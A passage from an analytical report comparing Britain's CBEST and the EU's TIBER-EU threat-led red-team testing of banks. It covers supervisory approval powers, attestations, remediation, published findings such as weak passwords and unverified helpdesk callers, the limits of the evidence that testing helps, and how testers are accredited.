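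The largest formal difference between CBEST and TIBER-EU is who must approve the attack plan. The plan matters because one that is too timid can spoil a good scenario. Under TIBER-EU, the control team and the test manager must both approve the plan before the attack begins, and both must approve any later change. Under CBEST, the control team accepts the plan and the supervisor receives a copy.

The British supervisor can still influence the plan. It can object to the draft at the validation workshop, and the red team needs its agreement for leg-ups. Wexcombe would also be unwise to ignore its comments, because the bank will have to deal with the same supervisor for years afterwards. A formal veto matters mainly when the two sides still disagree after talking. If Wexcombe accepted an undemanding plan over the supervisor's objections, the CBEST guide contains no procedure for stopping it at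 that point. The supervisor would have to argue that the test no longer met CBEST's minimum criteria, which include covering the systems behind a critical function from end to end.

Under TIBER-EU, if the control team and the test manager cannot agree on a crucial decision, such as a departure from the agreed scope, each can take the matter to a superior. The control team's superior might be the bank's chief risk officer or head of information security. The test manager's would normally be the head of the authority's testing team.

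### The power to reject testers or a whole test

Wexcombe must choose from a register of companies already accredited through the Bank of England's process, and it consults the supervisor about the choice. Under TIBER-EU, a bank must show the test manager evidence that its preferred companies meet the requirements, and it cannot sign the contract if the test manager finds that they do not. The British check therefore happens mostly before any particular test is arranged, while the European one happens during the preparation for each test.

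The test manager can also invalidate a test that has already begun. The ECB gives several examples of when this might happen:

- the threat intelligence provider or the red team has failed to do its job properly;
- someone has compromised the test, deliberately or through gross negligence;
- there are strong signs of foul play by any party;
- the quality, safety or secrecy of the test has suffered.

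The test manager must warn the head of the control team as soon as the test is at risk of becoming invalid, so that the bank has a chance to fix the problem. A bank whose test is invalid may continue it for its own benefit but will not receive an attestation. That loss is modest for a bank that volunteered, but much more serious for one legally required to be tested. The ECB reserves the right to end a significant bank's test and require the bank to repeat it, which could mean another year or more of work and new contracts with both outside companies.

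This is probably the test manager's strongest power, but it is too drastic for small problems. An official is unlikely to throw away months of work because one scenario was rather easy. The scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan each need separate approval, so the test manager can object earlier, with much less disruption for everyone.

British supervisors rely more on the testers to report manipulation by the bank. The Bank of England expects them to report the same kinds of manipulation as in STAR-FS, but to the supervisor rather than to CREST. The testers could also speak more freely to the supervisor without the bank present. The responsibility table gives the bank no part in the outside companies' final meeting with the supervisor, but the scheme's minimum criteria list the bank among those attending.

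### Who judges the result

Neither scheme has a pass mark, and the outside companies do much of the judging. In Britain, the supervisor uses their reports and their assessments of the bank's staff to form its own view of the bank's security.

Under TIBER-EU, the test manager checks that the red and blue teams' reports contain the required information, then decides whether to approve the bank's summary of the test. The summary must list the flags the red team captured and those it missed, any leg-ups, what the blue team detected, and the causes of successful attacks. A test manager who has attended the weekly meetings would be harder to mislead about whether the red team reached a flag than someone who saw only the finished summary.

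Kleijmeer and colleagues warn that authorities new to these tests may treat them as something a bank passes or fails, which they consider counterproductive. If Wexcombe expected to be graded, it would have reason to prefer narrow targets and gentle testers. If the red team reached every flag, the bank's managers would see the result as a failure, even though the test had helped the bank.

The result can still harm the bank, even though the test has no official pass or fail mark. Kleijmeer and colleagues found that supervisory authorities that take part in the tests can use the remediation plan when determining a bank's risk profile. Wexcombe's test might therefore lead to closer supervision.

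### Evidence the British supervisor does not see

The British supervisor receives the red team's report without names, addresses and similar details. The Bank of England also wants banks to remove system configuration details and command lines. Command lines, the exact instructions the red team typed, are often the best proof of what it did.

Suppose that, according to the report, the red team obtained a payments clerk's access rights because an administrator had reused a password. A specialist at the supervisor who had the technical evidence could check that explanation by following the steps, and might find that the real cause was a badly configured directory, which changing the password would do little to fix. Without the evidence, the specialist can question the red team but cannot check the explanation independently. The bank's control team also removes the details, so the bank has some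 influence over what its supervisor learns.

The Bank of England considers the full details of each test unnecessary for the supervisor's analysis, and storing them would be dangerous. If a supervisor kept complete reports on every large bank, one successful intruder could steal working attack routes into all of them. Leaving the details at each bank limits the damage from any single theft.

Several other rules reduce the risk that a bank will hide too much. The reports must not be "unnecessarily redacted", and the supervisor can request drafts and supporting information. Officials can also ask the red team about suspiciously vague passages at the review workshop, provided they understand the subject well enough to see what is missing.

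Under TIBER-EU, by contrast, the test manager receives the red and blue teams' reports with sensitive details included by default, but can ask for a version without them. The details help the test manager check the reports, but the authority then has to protect them. The ECB calls the reports highly sensitive and wants strict control over who sees them, how long anyone keeps them and how they are destroyed. An authority that doubts its own security can ask for reports with less sensitive detail.

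### What an attestation leaves out

A European attestation gives the dates of the test, the length of the attack and the critical functions in scope, including any that the red team did not test. It also records whether the bank used its own staff as testers, whether the outside companies met the required standards, which other authorities took part, and which documents the authority examined. It need not state how many flags the red team captured or how serious the weaknesses were, so banks with very different results could receive almost identical attestations.

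This makes sense for a document meant to help authorities in other member states decide whether to recognise a test. If those authorities also want the results, the bank can send them the summary and the remediation plan.

A certificate of security would also overstate what the test shows. The ECB describes the tests as snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments. The red team tries only a few routes of attack, and the bank may install new software the following week. An authority that had certified the bank as secure would be in an awkward position after a real attack.

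Others may read more into the attestation than it contains. A board member or journalist who hears that a bank "has its TIBER attestation" may well take this as praise for its defences. The list of functions that the red team did not test at least shows a careful reader part of what was left unexamined. The CBEST guide makes no provision for an attestation, so British banks have no such document.

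### Who can compel repairs

The British supervisor accepts the remediation plan and then tracks the repairs as it would any other regulatory work. In the ECB's table for TIBER-EU, the authority is only informed of the plan, but the framework itself requires the authority to approve the plan before issuing the attestation. This gives the authority more control over what the bank promises to repair than over the repairs themselves, many of which will take place after the attestation.

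For significant banks, the ECB assigns the follow-up to the joint supervisory team, a group of ECB and national officials who supervise one bank from day to day. The team relies on general banking law to enforce its requests. *Cyber Risk and Financial Stability* (2025), the International Monetary Fund's review of the euro area, describes how this works for findings of every kind. Supervisors grade each finding on a four-level scale, and the bank must submit a plan to deal with it. If a serious weakness keeps recurring, the ECB's Supervisory Board can include it in a formal decision, which legally obliges the bank to fix it. The ECB can also restrict or suspend a bank's activities, change its management or fine it. In the three years before the review, it had fined one supervised firm for breaking the rules on cyber risk.

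The single fine might suggest a reluctance to punish, but it is also consistent with banks doing what supervisors ask, and the IMF saw no general tendency among banks to delay repairs unnecessarily. The IMF did find that supervisors were producing findings faster than they could follow them up, so open cases were piling up. The ECB's supervisors had begun to treat less critical findings more lightly so they could concentrate on the urgent ones.

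The IMF suggested letting banks' internal or external auditors do more of the checking. This would save supervisors' time, but it is open to Gracie's objection that internal auditors struggle to keep up with the subject. An auditor can easily confirm that Wexcombe has written a new rule for suppliers' access, but needs more skill to establish whether the rule would stop the red team.

Supervisors have much less power over banks' technology suppliers than over the banks themselves. Under DORA, the EU's financial authorities oversee the most important suppliers and can fine them for withholding information, but can only recommend that they fix a weakness. As a last resort, authorities may require banks to stop using the service. The IMF points out that this could be very difficult or impossible for a bank that runs critical functions on a cloud company's computers. A red team might therefore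 find a serious weakness that the bank cannot fix and the supervisor cannot order the supplier to fix.

### The skill supervisors buy and the skill they keep

Under both schemes, supervisors need technical skill of their own, even though they can rely on companies that have it. The Bank of England includes cyber specialists as well as ordinary supervisors in the teams that follow CBEST tests. The ECB expects a test manager to have cyber expertise and experience of the financial sector and project management, and other specialists from the authority can help with particular steps. Kleijmeer and colleagues conclude that authorities need the skills to oversee tests, interpret the results and prescribe suitable repairs.

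The bank hires outside companies for their skill in attacking. These companies research the likely attackers, break in, move through the network unnoticed and, in Britain, assess the bank's staff. This work takes constant practice, and a supervisor would find it expensive to keep a team of first-rate attackers busy between tests.

The supervisor keeps the expertise to judge an attack that someone else has planned and carried out. At Wexcombe, its specialists would have to decide whether the scenarios are credible, whether the attack plan would really test them, and whether a leg-up gives the red team too much help. They would also have to interpret the results. If the red team never reached the payment gateway, the defences may have been excellent, or the red team may have spent eleven of its twelve weeks sending deceptive emails and hardly tried anything else. These two cases call for different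 responses, and a supervisor who could not tell them apart would depend entirely on the testers' opinion.

Authorities can get some of the expertise they need from other agencies. Kleijmeer and colleagues report that in some places national security agencies check the threat intelligence or contribute their own. An authority's workload also depends on how closely it follows each test. In Saudi Arabia, the central bank's "green team" oversees the test from start to finish. Singapore's authority was less involved in the tests and used its specialists mainly to assess banks' defences and follow up on repairs.

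Kleijmeer and colleagues suggest that authorities may shift their effort as they gain experience. A new authority might concentrate on the attack itself, perhaps because it fears an accident. A more experienced one might work hard on the scope and scenarios, step back while the red team is active, and return for the repairs. They present this as a theoretical pattern rather than a finding, but it fits the division of skill described above. Once the attack has begun, the red team knows best what to try next, and the supervisor has already had most of its chances to improve the test.

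### Whether supervisors have enough specialists

The IMF collected its evidence in early 2025, just after DORA began to apply and before any of its compulsory tests had taken place. It described the number of cyber supervisors at the ECB as "comparatively strong" but said they were already working at capacity. The larger joint supervisory teams had their own specialists, while smaller teams relied on general supervisors who had learned something about the subject. The ECB was setting up a shared pool of experts to help the smaller teams.

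The ECB expected slightly more than 100 tests of significant banks every three years, or roughly 35 a year. Since an EU test can easily last a year, about 35 might be under way at any time, each with a test manager and at least one deputy. The number of staff needed cannot be calculated directly from these figures, because one official can follow several tests and the ECB can assign tests to national authorities. Still, the tests add a lot of work for people who were already fully occupied.

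The ECB had approved additional posts. The IMF doubted that the ECB could easily fill them all, because few people have the right skills and the EU's other financial authorities were trying to hire the same people. Banks and testing companies presumably want them too. The ECB hoped to train some of its existing staff.

Outside bank supervision, the IMF's review found that only three regular members of staff oversaw the cyber risks of the TARGET services, the systems through which the euro area settles large payments and securities trades. The IMF judged this too few for regular inspections or detailed studies of particular risks. The systems had undergone one TIBER-EU test, which the IMF considered to be of high quality and which had led to further improvements. In its view, the test made up for only part of the weakness in oversight, because threat-led tests are not suited to finding out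 whether a system could recover from a hardware failure or another accident. A hardware failure caused a major outage of the TARGET services in February 2025.

### Keeping test managers apart from day-to-day supervisors

The ECB strongly encourages authorities to choose test managers who do not also supervise the bank. It says this protects the effectiveness of the test and what the bank learns from it. Presumably the concern is that a bank will be less candid with its own supervisor. A control team that suspects a forgotten server is badly protected should want to include it in the test, but it may hesitate if the test manager will also write the bank's next risk assessment.

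The framework leaves the final decision to each authority. Some involve the bank's supervisors throughout the test, while others formally exclude them.

There are also good arguments for linking the two roles. Supervisors know the bank, so they may notice that it has left an important service out of the scope. They will still be supervising the bank after the test manager has moved on to another, and they have the legal power to insist on repairs. It would also be strange for a public authority to learn that criminals could halt a large bank's payments and keep this from the officials responsible for the bank.

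The British authorities accept these arguments and make CBEST part of normal supervision, with supervisors and cyber specialists in the same team. For significant banks in the euro area, the ECB has chosen something in between. Its central testing team belongs to the inspections department, separate from the joint supervisory teams. The joint supervisory team comments on the scope, leaves the test manager to run the test, and afterwards assesses the results and follows up on the repairs. The ECB describes the test as both a learning experience for the bank and a supervisory tool.

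This compromise seems sensible, though it protects candour only in part. The bank knows from the start that its supervisors will see the results, so it still has a reason to steer the test away from its worst weaknesses. That temptation may be reduced because, according to the IMF, a bank's rating for operational resilience does not affect how much capital the ECB requires it to hold. A poor result may still bring the bank more questions and more repairs.

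### How inspections differ

The ECB also sends its own inspectors into banks. An inspection of technology and cyber risk typically lasts six to ten weeks and involves several specialists from the ECB and national authorities. The joint supervisory team asks for the inspection and identifies the areas of concern. The inspectors then gather evidence and test the bank's controls themselves. At the highest intensity, they sometimes use software to examine every record of a certain kind instead of a sample.

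An inspection gives the supervisor much more direct control. If inspectors wanted to know whether Wexcombe's suppliers had too much access, they could go through the list of accounts with the server names left in, decide for themselves what counted as excessive and write the finding. They could also examine back-ups and recovery plans, which a red team mostly does not examine.

The bank knows that inspectors are present, and inspectors do not normally try to break in. They might find that an alarm works and that the instructions for responding to it are clear, but they would not learn whether a tired analyst on a night shift would dismiss the alarm.

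Supervisors could employ their own red teams and have both secrecy and direct evidence, but they would then have to compete for skilled attackers as well as for the specialists they already struggle to hire. They would also take on the risk of an accident, such as halting a large bank's payments by mistake. That would cause harm that supervision is meant to prevent, and the bank could reasonably hold them to account. The existing division of work leaves that risk with the bank, which knows its own systems best.

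### How skilled person reviews differ

British law offers another way to use outside experts. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA or the PRA can require a firm to provide a report by a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It either appoints the skilled person itself or approves the firm's choice, and the firm pays in both cases.

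As with CBEST, the regulator draws on outside expertise at the firm's expense. But in a CBEST test the expert works for the firm. Wexcombe signs the contract with its red team, manages the attack and accepts the final report. A skilled person answers the regulator's questions, and when the regulator makes the appointment, the firm does not choose the expert. This independence from the firm is a clear advantage in a dispute about facts, such as whether a bank has misled its customers.

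A skilled person's review would be less suitable for a secret attack on live systems. The red team needs a control team to supply accounts, watch for accidents and keep the defenders' alarm from spreading, and the bank is more likely to do this well if it regards the test as its own. The review is also an open inquiry, in which staff answer questions and hand over documents, so it has the same limitation as an inspection.

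The two tools could work together after a test. Suppose Wexcombe reported that it had restricted its suppliers' access, but the supervisor doubted this and had no specialist available to check. The supervisor could use section 166 to commission a report on that one repair. The skilled person could examine the accounts, server names and command lines inside the bank and give the supervisor a conclusion, so the supervisor would not need to store those details.

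## What the results show, and what they cannot show

The British authorities publish a summary of each year's CBEST findings without naming the firms. The summary for 2025 covers 13 tests, in which the Bank of England counted 469 "successful tactics". For the first time, the Bank described the red teams' methods using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. A tactic in ATT&CK is a broad aim, such as getting in or avoiding detection. The catalogue lists far fewer than 469 tactics, so the figure presumably counts each time a red team achieved one.

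Most of the weaknesses behind these successes were ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and on shared drives with little protection. Administrators' accounts had too few restrictions. Some firms had not separated their software development systems from those that serve customers. Others had poorly configured monitoring software, so they missed the early stages of an attack or data leaving the network. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

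These weaknesses are more dangerous in combination. An attacker could learn from social media who works in Wexcombe's payments department, ring the helpdesk posing as one of them, and ask for a new password. Once inside, the attacker might find an administrator's password in a spreadsheet, use it to log in to a development system, and move from there to the live payment system because nothing separates the two. Each step would look much like ordinary work, and none would require an unknown software flaw.

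### The same weaknesses every year

The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) was the first of these summaries that the authorities published in full, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA, BoE and PRA publish annual CBEST thematic report* (2023). The table compares its main findings with those that the Bank of England published for 2024 and 2025:

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
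| Passwords | Left in internal files that were easy to reach | Weak, or stored as plain text | Weak, or stored as plain text, some in spreadsheets |
| Access rights | Accounts could do more than their purpose required | Too few limits on administrators; shared accounts | Too few limits on administrators and automated accounts |
| Network separation | Corporate networks insufficiently divided | "Flat" networks; development not separated from live systems | Critical systems not separated; development not separated from live systems |
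| Detection and response | Missing records; too few specialists | Data theft missed; intruders not contained after discovery | Data theft and early stages of attacks missed |
| Deception of staff | Sensitive details in job descriptions and on social media | Phishing; staff talked into revealing passwords | Phishing; helpdesks that did not check callers |

The Bank doesn't publish how many firms had each weakness, so a problem on the list might have affected two of the 13 firms or 12 of them. The group of firms presumably also changes each year. The table therefore cannot show that any particular bank failed to fix the weaknesses found in its test, but it does show that red teams were still exploiting basic weaknesses at some of Britain's most important financial firms more than ten years after CBEST began.

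One possible reason is that firms are slow to learn from each other's tests. The authorities publish the findings so that firms not tested that year can look for the same problems. But Kleijmeer and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 survey that most firms may already struggle to fix their own weaknesses, let alone those a red team found at other firms.

Changes between the yearly lists are harder to interpret than the repetition. Only the 2025 list names helpdesks. In the same publication, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes a criminal group called Scattered Spider, which persuaded helpdesk staff to reset passwords. Red teams copy current attackers, so helpdesks may be on the list only because red teams tried this method more often. The 2024 list includes firms that discovered the red team but could not contain it. The 2025 list does not mention this problem, but that is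 no evidence that firms have solved it.

The 2023 publication also gives examples of defences that worked. Some firms had passwords that resisted cracking by the red team, or networks with strong divisions around critical systems. Some defenders removed the intruders before they could affect an important service. The technical findings for 2024 and 2025 list only weaknesses, so anyone who reads those alone may think the red team always succeeds.

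### 469 successes out of how many attempts?

The Bank of England does not say how many attempts failed, so the published figure does not show how well the firms' defences worked. They hardly worked at all if the red teams made 500 attempts in total, but they stopped about 95% of attempts if the red teams made 10,000.

Even a red team that wanted to report its attempts would have trouble counting them. In a "password spray", attackers try one common password on many accounts. If they try it on a thousand accounts and get into one, the same breach can be counted as one success in a thousand attempts or one success in one attempt, depending on whether an "attempt" means each login or the whole spray.

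The successes also differ greatly in importance. Collecting employees' names from public web pages works against almost any company, while gaining the access needed to approve a false payment is much harder. Some successes may have depended on a leg-up. A skilled red team also abandons hopeless routes early, which would raise its success rate even if the bank's defences were no weaker.

The 2025 figures cannot be compared directly with those for 2022 because they count different things. The Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023) drew on more than 350 findings from tests of 14 firms, or about 25 per firm. The 2025 figure is about 36 successful tactics per test. A finding is a weakness, while a successful tactic is a step in an attack, so one reused password could produce a single finding and several successful steps. The higher figure for 2025 therefore does not show that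 security got worse. The detailed findings for 2022 might have helped with the comparison, but they are in an appendix that the authorities did not publish, as the web page for the Bank of England's *Letter from the Bank, PRA, and FCA ‘2022 CBEST thematic findings’* notes.

Readers would learn more from figures on how many flags the red teams captured, how many of those they captured without help, and how long the teams went unnoticed. The authorities should be able to compile most of this from the test reports, and a criminal could learn little about any one firm from totals for 13 unnamed firms.

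A bank can act on an individual finding without knowing how often such attacks succeed. If a red team got a clerk's password by phoning Wexcombe's helpdesk, then the helpdesk can be tricked into giving out passwords, however many other attempts failed.

### High scores for threat intelligence

In the same 2025 tests, firms' threat intelligence scores were above target in all four areas assessed. Most firms rated themselves highest for day-to-day intelligence work, such as collecting information about attackers and passing it on, and lowest for planning that work and deciding what the business needs from it.

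The banks may have scored themselves too generously, and Gracie's objection to questionnaires applies here too, but the high scores could also be accurate. They cover the department that studies attackers, not the departments that set passwords or run helpdesks. Wexcombe's analysts could write an excellent warning about criminals who impersonate employees on the phone while the helpdesk went on resetting passwords for anyone who asked. Wexcombe would then deserve its high score, and the red team could still succeed. The Bank of England suggests there may be a gap between the intelligence that firms produce and what their businesses need.

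So high scores for threat intelligence are a poor guide to whether a bank can keep attackers out. The results don't show that the scores are wrong or that threat intelligence is useless. The Bank of England doesn't explain how the targets were set, so they may have been low enough to beat easily. It also doesn't say whether the firms with the best scores had the weakest passwords.

The scores also changed abruptly. Day-to-day intelligence work was one of the two weakest areas in 2023 and 2024, and the strongest in 2025. Firms may have improved, but assessing a different group of firms could produce the same change. One of the four areas also had a new name in 2025, which suggests that CREST had revised the assessment.

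### What other countries have found

Kleijmeer and colleagues collected evidence from eight financial authorities through a questionnaire and interviews, and spoke to a few private experts. Six authorities ran a scheme or were setting one up, while the other two, in Argentina and Mexico, had none. The authorities reported that tests exposed weaknesses, made departments work together and made boards take more responsibility for cyber risk. They also found it difficult to get tests of consistent quality from different companies.

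The survey is useful evidence of what the authorities running the schemes have observed. But those authorities were judging their own programmes, and the survey did not compare tested banks with untested ones. One of its three authors worked for the Dutch central bank, which had helped create TIBER-EU.

The most critical evidence comes from Japan, where the law does not require threat-led tests and the supervisor does not oversee each one. *Study on the effective conduct of TLPT by financial institutions* (Kitahara, 2025) draws partly on cases that Japan's Financial Services Agency collected from banks in its 2023 business year. Kitahara is a research fellow at the agency and has also worked as an inspector, but writes in a personal capacity. Some banks had warned their defenders about the test. Some had used only general information about threats, or had saved money by leaving out the intelligence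 work and the assessment of the defenders. In other cases the testers followed a pre-agreed route and did not look for a way round obstacles.

The reporting could be just as poor. In one case, staff told senior managers only that the results were "favorable", leaving out weaknesses that could have seriously affected the bank's operations. In another, the security department stopped reporting serious problems because they resembled earlier ones. Kitahara also found banks that tested every year and kept finding the same weaknesses, possibly because they had fixed only the system they tested and then tested a different one.

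Kitahara gives no figures for how common these failures were, and the agency's collection also included good tests. The cases still help explain why European supervisors insist on approving so many documents. Test managers would refuse a test without threat intelligence and would object if the bank had warned its defenders. It is less clear that they could stop a bank from repairing one system and neglecting a similar one, since much of the repair work happens after their involvement ends.

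European central banks have published accounts of their experience with the tests more often than measurements of the tests' effects. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2019) concentrates on how the Dutch central bank set up its scheme and what it learned from the first rounds. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Testing with ethical hackers continues in the financial sector* (2021) reports that the bank and the participating firms would continue because of their "good experiences", but gives no figures for the effect. According to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a Danish official went further at a seminar in March 2026 and credited the tests with improving resilience across the financial sector. The published summary gives no figures to support this either.

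The German evidence is more concrete. Sinn (2022), in *TIBER-DE Cyber-Resilienz-Tests im Finanzsektor*, presented lessons from the tests that the German central bank had followed. In several cases, red teams got in by trying the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" on many accounts. Employees left doors open while they smoked, and some noticed intruders in the building but let them go. Sinn concluded that detecting an attack is not the same as stopping it, which fits the containment failures the Bank of England reported in 2024.

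Sinn did not publish the number of tests behind these examples. Burgau and Pausewang (2024) report in *Simulating attacks to enhance security* that more than 20 German firms had taken voluntary tests since 2020, some several times. Firms that volunteer may be unusually confident or unusually worried, so their results are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

### How far a test falls short of a real attack

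Sinn estimated that a typical German test required about 100 person-days of work from the red team, or two people working full time for ten weeks. A hostile state could assign far more people to a bank it wanted to damage. Kitahara points out that real attackers may get in, hide and wait before doing anything else. A red team can imitate some of this patience in twelve weeks but not in one, and Kitahara considers a one-week test little different from an ordinary search for weaknesses.

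Sinn lists some advanced methods that red teams use, including software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, unauthorised devices connected to the bank's network, and phone calls that trick employees into helping the attackers past a second log-in check. But the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, stresses that simulated attacks stay within ethical and legal limits. Red teams can therefore act out only the later stages of the blackmail scenarios mentioned in the Bank of England's 2023 findings.

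Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* explains that a test must not affect critical systems. A red team can therefore show that it could have wiped Wexcombe's payment records, but not whether Wexcombe could have restored them by the next morning.

Some testers stop even earlier. Kitahara notes that in practice they treat obtaining administrator rights as a success. This leaves out the part of the attack that matters most to customers. An administrator at Wexcombe might have complete control of the payment system's computers but still be unable to send a large payment, because two clerks have to approve it. If the red team stops once it has administrator rights, the bank does not learn whether that last safeguard works.

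Some departures from reality work against the bank. Without the inside information and leg-ups that a red team receives, a real attacker might have taken much longer to reach the same flag, or given up and tried a different bank. A real attacker could therefore do better or worse than the red team did.

### Attackers who use AI

Supervisors have warned repeatedly in 2026 that artificial intelligence is helping attackers. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, explains in *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) that AI models can find more software flaws, and find them faster, which gives attackers more chances to exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it. It adds that the same tools may in time also speed up repairs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in its contribution to the 2025 CBEST findings that AI has made phishing easier and that staff may find malicious messages harder to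 recognise.

At the March 2026 seminar, a speaker from a technology company said that attacks that once took weeks to prepare now take days. The speaker also cited a report that traced 44% of initial incidents to flaws in other companies' software, which attackers increasingly find and exploit with AI tools. The company has an interest in the subject because it uses AI agents for its own security and provides services to banks. However, an official on the panel agreed that attackers are using AI more.

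These warnings have not yet led to an obvious change in the tests. The Bank of England introduced no new requirements with its 2025 findings. Norges Bank's executive board recommended more frequent security testing in general but did not propose a new kind of threat-led test. The Danish Financial Supervisory Authority tried a new method in response to AI and other threats, but its *Strengthened Preparedness for Cyber-attacks* (2026) describes a joint stress test of how the sector would cope with disruption, not a secret attack.

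The schemes can adapt to new methods of attack without new rules, because the threat intelligence provider describes the attackers active at the time. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails in an employee's style, the red team can do the same. Red teams could also use AI to search for flaws, and so do more in their twelve weeks.

The timetable is a bigger problem. If attackers can now prepare in days, a bank may face several new methods of attack in the three years between compulsory tests. Testing every bank each year would need far more red teams and test managers than the authorities can easily find. Norges Bank suggests more frequent ordinary tests, which would catch some new flaws, but defenders would usually know about these tests beforehand.

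### Do the tests reduce real incidents?

None of the evidence so far establishes that testing a bank reduces the number of successful attacks on it. The most convincing way to find out would be to randomly choose which of the banks due for a test go first, then compare the number of serious break-ins at the banks already tested with the number at those still waiting. Random selection should make the two groups similar in every other way.

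DORA offers something close to this opportunity. By March 2026, about 80 banking groups had received notice that they must undergo tests, according to Eurofi's summary, and the authorities cannot test them all at once. Burgau and Pausewang explain that in Germany the authorities schedule tests by priority and take account of how recently a firm was tested, so the order is not random. If the riskiest banks go first, they may suffer more attacks afterwards than the banks still waiting, even if the tests help. The authorities could avoid this bias by drawing lots among banks of equal priority.

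Even then, there would be few break-ins to compare. Suppose that one large bank in fifty suffers a serious break-in each year, and that a test halves the risk. Over three years, one would expect about one break-in among 40 tested banks and two or three among 40 still waiting. Luck could easily produce that difference, and by then the waiting banks would be due for their own tests. The disasters that supervisors fear most are rarer still. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council noted in its 2025 annual report that cyber incidents had not yet caused a significant systemic event in the country's financial sector, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

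Researchers would also have to choose carefully what to count. An official at the March 2026 seminar said 38% of the major incidents banks report relate to changes in their own technology, such as a faulty update, and a red team does little to prevent those. A test may also teach defenders to notice intruders they would previously have missed. The bank would then report more incidents after the test, even though it had become safer.

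Comparing today's tested and untested firms would be easier but much less reliable. Supervisors select the largest banks, which have bigger security budgets and attract more determined attackers than small savings banks do. Either factor could explain a difference in incidents between the two groups, whether or not the tests had any effect.

Looking at the whole industry does not solve the problem. The Norwegian supervisor, Finanstilsynet, infers in *Risk and vulnerability analyses 2026* (2026) from the stable operation of payment services in 2025 that firms have good defences against digital attacks. That may be right, but attackers might instead have concentrated on other countries that year. Even if good defences explain the stability, tests are only one of many things banks do to protect themselves.

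Outsiders can't attempt most of these comparisons because they don't know which banks the authorities tested, when, or with what result. Even inside a central bank, few people may have this information. In Verbond van Verzekeraars' *We always work with code names*, a member of the Dutch testing team explains that the team keeps apart from the central bank's supervisors and does not share test results. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but the authorities could do the analysis themselves and publish only the totals.

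Denmark may already have some of the necessary data. Danmarks Nationalbank reports that the financial sector's cyber maturity was surveyed in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022, and another survey followed in 2024. The Danish tests began in January 2019, so two surveys came before them and three after. If firms that underwent tests improved more than similar firms that did not, this would be modest evidence that the tests help. It would be weaker evidence than a count of break-ins, because a firm can score well on a survey and still have careless helpdesk staff.

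### Learning instead of measurement

The people who run these schemes can reply that the tests are being judged on something they were not designed to do. The Dutch central bank's *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)* describes the aim as insight into a firm's strengths and weaknesses. The Deutsche Bundesbank regards a test as successful if the parties carried it out correctly, whatever the red team achieved.

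The tests are meant to help banks learn. Grades would tempt banks to ask for easy tests, which is a good reason not to rank them by their results. The focus on learning also justifies choosing attacks for what they might teach, even though giving every bank the same attacks would make the results easier to compare.

But the authorities can check for the effects of learning. A bank that has learned from a test should have fixed the weakness, looked for it in other systems, and made the next red team's work harder. Supervisors already track the fix through the remediation plan. To check the other two, they could compare two tests of the same bank and record which weaknesses reappeared. The comparison would be rough because the second red team would use different scenarios, but a bank that still kept administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet three years later would clearly have learned little.

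The need for such checks may grow now that the law requires the tests. Richter and Wellischowitsch (2025) warn in *Biases in Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, an article in the Austrian central bank's financial stability report, that compulsory tests could become a formality with no real benefit. Banks that volunteer usually want to learn how well their defences work, but a bank that has to take part may mainly want the attestation, which it can get without learning anything.

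## How testers are qualified in Britain and in the EU

Wexcombe's red team would work for weeks inside the systems that send the bank's payments. Careless testers could crash those systems, and unskilled ones could miss a route that a criminal would find. Britain and the EU both try to screen out such testers, Britain mainly by approving companies in advance and the EU by checking them for each test.

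Accreditation is the formal approval of a company, based on how it works and whom it employs. Certification applies to an individual, who has usually passed an exam. In a case-by-case check, one bank examines one company for one job. The bank might read the testers' CVs, talk to former clients and ask what else the company sells to the bank.

Exams are best at verifying knowledge. All candidates face the same standard, and a bank can rely on the result without its own expert. But an exam lasts hours or days, so it can't show whether someone would stay patient and careful through a twelve-week attack.

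References are better evidence of experience, because a former client knows whether the red team kept to the agreed limits and wrote a useful report. But the testing company chooses which clients to name, and those clients may not be free to say much because threat-led tests are secret.

Good conduct is harder to verify in advance. An accrediting body with an enforceable code can collect complaints from many customers, whereas a single bank sees only its own test. But the body still depends on someone complaining, and the harm may have happened by then.

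A tester's independence depends on which bank it is testing, so it can only be checked case by case. A company that installed Wexcombe's monitoring software last year has a reason not to show that the software is useless, but it could test another bank without that conflict of interest.

### Accreditation in Britain

A company that wants CBEST work must go through an accreditation process run by the Bank of England, belong to CREST, and employ people who hold particular CREST certificates. The Bank's guide also calls CREST the "accreditation body", which makes it slightly unclear who does what. The Bank reviewed CREST's procedure for approving companies and its codes of conduct and ethics, and added requirements for financial work. CREST publishes the register of companies. Banks can choose only from this register, but the guide doesn't give the number of companies on it.

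CREST offers one certificate for intelligence work and two for attacks:

- The Certified Threat Intelligence Manager exam covers the knowledge and expertise needed to lead a team that produces threat intelligence.
- The Certified Simulated Attack Manager exam covers penetration testing, project management, and the control of risks to working systems during a test.
- The Certified Simulated Attack Specialist certificate is for people with a lot of experience in the techniques of simulated attacks.

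CREST developed the two attack certificates with the regulators and the industry. Separating the manager from the specialist makes sense because someone skilled at breaking in may be a poor judge of when to stop. At Wexcombe, the specialist might find a way from the supplier's connection to the payment gateway, and the manager would have to judge whether the tool they planned to use could bring the gateway down.

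The regulators assessed the exams and accepted them as proof of skill, knowledge and competence. The Bank of England also claims that combining the two attack roles "ensures that the highest standard of testing can be provided", which is more than an exam can ensure. Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong are more cautious in their survey for the Financial Stability Institute, where they say that accreditation sets a baseline for providers' skills but doesn't guarantee the quality of a test.

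Certified staff sign off all of a test's major activities and documents on the testing company's behalf, but less qualified colleagues may do some of the work. The Bank of England expects the tested firm to alert the regulators if it suspects underqualified staff are doing important parts of the test, or if the testing company loses its approved status during the test. Anyone who doubts a tester's certificate can email CREST to check it.

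CREST's members must also follow its code of conduct, and either side can refer a complaint to CREST during a test. If Wexcombe believes its red team has manipulated the test or the results, it must report this to CREST for investigation.

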